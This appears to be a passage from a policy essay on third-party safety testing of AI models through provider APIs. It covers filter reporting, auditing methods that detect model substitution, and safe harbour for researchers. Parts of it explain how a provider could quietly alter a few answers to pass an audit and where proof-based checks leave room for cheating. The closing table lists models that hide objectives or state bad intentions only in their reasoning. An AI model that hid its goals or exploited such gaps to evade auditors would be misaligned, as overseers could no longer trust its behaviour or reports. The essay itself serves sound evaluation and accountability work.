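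Some Microsoft and Google customers can already have filters report what they detect without blocking it. In the earlier example, a classifier stopped 300 of 1,000 harmful requests, so the model's own unsafe rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%. If an evaluator lets those 300 requests through and finds 20 unsafe replies, adding them to the 35 already found gives a rate of 55 / 1,000, or 5.5%. The evaluator also learns that the filter catches 20 of the 55 unsafe replies and blocks 280 requests that the model would have answered safely or refused.

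A fixed version has to include the template and the filters, because classifier changes altered Fable 5's scores while the model's name stayed the same. Test accounts should be exempt only from automatic suspension, so a provider could still have a person review an account and close it if somebody had stolen the key.

Bucknall and Trager's list also included fine-tuning, which was the most effective method in the 2025 sandbagging games. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it would need its own interface.

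### Distillation, leaks and engineering time

Raw reasoning traces carry the greatest risk of distillation because rivals want them to train their own models. Providers could limit each evaluator to a few thousand traces and forbid training on them. Some risk would remain, but ordinary access also carries risk, since, as Bucknall and Trager point out, competitors can improve their own models by training on normal API output.

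Log-probabilities can reveal a model's approximate size, and even that could be useful to rivals because it gives them a target. The provider can limit this by returning only a rounded total log-probability for an answer the evaluator supplies. An evaluator who scored millions of answers could still recover more, so the provider would also need to cap requests.

Reporting filter decisions needs the most care, because someone who could see the decision on every request without risk of losing their account could learn what the filter misses. Providers could withhold the decisions until a test ends and report only totals to evaluators who don't need individual results.

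The engineering cost is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's staff had to work around the missing prefill when they tested Claude Opus 4.6, so the company may not have an internal version with prefill ready to share. Keeping old models available also takes chips that could serve paying customers. Bucknall and Trager suggest building the research API either on the commercial system or as a separate service. The separate service would be more secure but would presumably cost more.

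Some of this work would also benefit the companies. One commenter in *Model access for third-parties* argues that AI companies will want to rely less on trusting their own employees, so they will need interfaces that stay safe even if the user is hostile. Such interfaces would also make it easier to admit outsiders. The same commenter argues that giving access to, say, one outsider for every five employees who have it wouldn't increase the risk much.

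A standard evaluator interface would also make published results easier to interpret. Commenters in that discussion suggested that evaluators might keep special access secret because disclosing it attracts hackers and prompts other groups to ask for the same access. Others thought this was a poor reason for secrecy. If companies offered a published set of features, an evaluator could name the set without negotiating what to disclose.

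Giving vetted evaluators role sampling and editable history seems to place little burden on the provider relative to the testing it would make possible again. Raw traces and long-lived model versions are more valuable but would burden the provider more.

### When the provider knows which requests are tests

A serious drawback of a registered evaluator account is that the provider can tell which requests are tests. The provider could answer them with a better-behaved model or a stricter filter. Even without intending to deceive anyone, staff might fix the problems they see evaluators finding and leave similar ones alone.

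Something similar has happened outside AI testing. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. As a result, the regulators' searches returned fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced a systematic filter for them.

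A provider may need to change very few answers to pass a test. Godinot and colleagues consider a system that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people. An auditor measures the gap between the groups' approval rates and fails the system if the gap exceeds a limit. The number of answers the provider has to change is at least

(true gap − limit) × size of the smaller group.

If each group has 200 people and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the limit, the provider can pass by changing 0.01 × 200 = 2 of the 400 answers. Safety tests have the same problem. If a model gives 35 unsafe replies to 1,000 requests and the limit is 3%, the provider can pass by replacing five of the unsafe replies.

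One defence is to include check questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from an ordinary account. If the provider changes m of n answers and can't recognise any of the k check questions, the chance of catching at least one change is about

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

If the provider changed two of 400 answers, 20 check questions would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. If it had to change 40 answers, the chance would be 88%.

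Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force the provider to change more answers. The provider answers a much larger set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then looks up a subset of them with private information retrieval, a form of encrypted lookup that hides which entries someone has read. Since the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, it has to alter many more to be confident of passing the audit.

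This could work for a fixed list of questions. It wouldn't suit most tests of AI agents, because each message depends on the model's previous reply. Generating thousands of long answers that go unused would also be expensive, and the provider would have to cooperate.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that existing defences assume an honest auditor. If a company colluded with an auditor who reported false results, hiding the questions from the company wouldn't help.

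### Checking that evaluators and customers get the same model

| Remedy | What it can establish | Present limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced accounts | How the provider treats an ordinary customer who asks these questions | No special features, possible suspension, and terms that may forbid the test |
| Matched requests through both routes | Whether evaluators and customers get detectably different replies | Misses small or occasional differences |
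| Watermarked reasoning summaries | Which model wrote the summary | Doesn't identify the model that wrote the answer |
| Trusted hardware | Which software and weights a protected chip ran | Requires trust in the chip maker and works only on some chips |
| Cryptographic proof | That the provider's computation matches a published commitment | Slow, and so far demonstrated mainly on small models |

Unannounced accounts are the simplest remedy. An evaluator can use a registered account to help explain why a model fails and an unannounced one to help check that customers receive the same model. But a provider can also recognise a test from its content, so it may still identify a famous benchmark sent from an unannounced account.

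For matched requests, the evaluator sends similar questions through both accounts, and the evaluator account has the same filters and settings as a customer's. Randomly splitting one pool of questions between the accounts is better than sending the same questions through both, because identical text would let the provider link the accounts. The evaluator then compares the two sets of replies with a two-sample test.

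This would partly fill a gap in current methods. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveyed ways to verify which model a provider is running, and found only one that a customer could use alone, the two-sample test by Gao and colleagues. Testers have no reference weights for a closed model, but the evaluator account would give them another set of replies to compare.

This test would need large samples, though. Suppose customers get unsafe replies to 5% of harmful requests and evaluators get them to 3%. The evaluator would need about 1,500 requests through each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for hidden changes. An ordinary account that sent 1,500 harmful requests might be suspended before the test was finished. Comparing harmless behaviour, such as sycophancy, would be easier, and any difference there could be treated as a reason to investigate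 further.

Watermarks would let an auditor check whether a single reply came from the right model. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each model a secret list of words and train a small add-on that makes its reasoning summaries use those words more often. The auditor counts the listed words in a summary. Suppose the right model's 200-token summaries contain 80 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A summary with only 50 would be about four standard deviations too low, which would be strong evidence that a different model wrote it.

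The test works only if the provider takes part, and heavy rewriting or deliberate imitation can defeat it. A more basic problem with using it on Claude is that a separate model writes Claude's summaries, so a watermark there could identify the summariser rather than the model that answered the question.

### Hardware and cryptographic proof

A provider could sign each reply record. The signature wouldn't prove that the record is true, but it would prove who made it, so a customer could hold the provider responsible for a false record.

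Trusted hardware goes further by having a protected part of the chip measure the software and weights it has loaded and sign the result. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes this as the most robust defence against a provider substituting a model, and reports no software method that works reliably against a determined provider. To use the signed result, outsiders would need to inspect the serving software and know the expected fingerprint of the weights.

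In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that customers would then have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence by letting a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers involved, such as the weights. These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an early system, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it replaces some of the cryptographic guarantees with an assumption about how models behave, and its proofs are megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The proofs in *NanoZK* (2026) take minutes and are intended for uses that can wait, such as auditing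 a sample of replies.

Song's system is designed for closed commercial models. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. It then serves customers at normal speed while recording intermediate results. Afterwards, the system picks random pieces of the calculation, and the provider proves they were correct.

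Sampling makes the proof cheaper but leaves room for cheating. By default, the system is designed to catch a provider that gets at least half of the calculation wrong. Each random check then has at least a 50% chance of finding a bad piece, so the chance that 105 checks all miss is at most 0.5¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, its total chance of success is below

2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

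or less than one in a trillion. The system uses three such groups of checks, 315 in all.

A provider that skips slightly less than half of the work can pass every time. Song argues that realistic substitutions are cruder, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes every piece of the work wrong. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

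Song's main test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and weaker security settings. Producing the proof took 450 seconds on one graphics processor, and an ordinary computer could check such a proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song also ran part of the system on a 30-billion-parameter model, but with public weights, so the test didn't show that the method can keep a large closed model's weights secret.

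The current version of the proof doesn't cover several components that confuse testers, including separate classifiers, reasoning summaries and compaction, unless the provider makes a commitment for those models too. It also shows only that the provider followed its committed rules. If those rules included hidden instructions to weaken answers about AI research, a valid proof wouldn't reveal them to the customer. The proof would therefore work best alongside the alterations field in the reply record.

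### Permission to run the tests

Even if an API has the features testers need, using them may still break the provider's rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* says that leading companies' terms prohibit outside safety research and expose researchers to bans or legal action. For example, the terms don't let researchers try to bypass a chatbot's safeguards to assess a national security threat.

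The rules are also unclear. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that companies often claimed to support independent research without saying which tests they allowed. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but researchers still hesitated because they couldn't know in advance whether a company would object. NTIA lists legal liability among the main risks of outside testing and notes that a 2021 Supreme Court decision on computer-crime law didn't fully remove researchers' fears.

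In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that a company won't punish people who test its systems in good faith. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing and promise not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne intended it to extend existing protections for security researchers, including a US Justice Department policy, to AI.

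A safe harbor promise binds only the companies that make it, and only for the systems they include. HackerOne's *Safe harbor* page defines good-faith security research as work on security flaws, a definition that fits a study of stolen passwords better than a study of flattery or political bias.

An automatic system can still suspend a tester whom the company has promised not to sue, so a safe harbour also needs a quick way to restore access. If testers have to register beforehand to get protection, the company again knows which requests are tests, so it would be better to protect people who use an ordinary account, follow published limits and tell the company afterwards.

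### The smallest change for each failure

The table lists the least demanding change that would expose each problem, or at least give testers a way to look for it.

| Hidden failure or source of error | Smallest useful change | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The server ignores a setting | An error for unsupported settings | Every customer |
| A host uses a faulty chat template | A template version in each reply | Every customer |
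| The parser discards a tool call | A notice that it couldn't read part of the output | Every customer |
| A classifier's stop looks like the model's refusal | The name of the component that ended the reply | Every customer |
| A fallback model writes the answer | The exact model version for each part of the reply | Every customer |
| A hidden safeguard weakens the answer | An alterations field that can't be blank | Every customer |
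| The server drops earlier reasoning | The same field, on by default | Every customer |
| Compaction removes a warning | A readable copy of the shortened conversation | Vetted evaluators |
| A new system prompt changes the app's answers | A prompt version number in the app | Every user |
| The model conceals knowledge or an objective | Sampling from any role, including prefill | Vetted evaluators |
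| The model rarely gives a dangerous answer | A rounded score for supplied text | Vetted evaluators |
| The model states a bad intention only in its reasoning | Raw reasoning traces | Vetted evaluators |
| One earlier fact causes the misbehaviour | Editable history | Vetted evaluators |
| A filter hides the model's own unsafe replies | Filter reports without blocking | Vetted evaluators |
| A suspension cuts a long test short | Human review before suspension | Vetted evaluators |
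| A model's behaviour changes between two tests | A fixed version of the weights, template and filters | Vetted evaluators |
| The provider treats test traffic differently | Legal protection for tests from ordinary accounts | Anyone testing in good faith |
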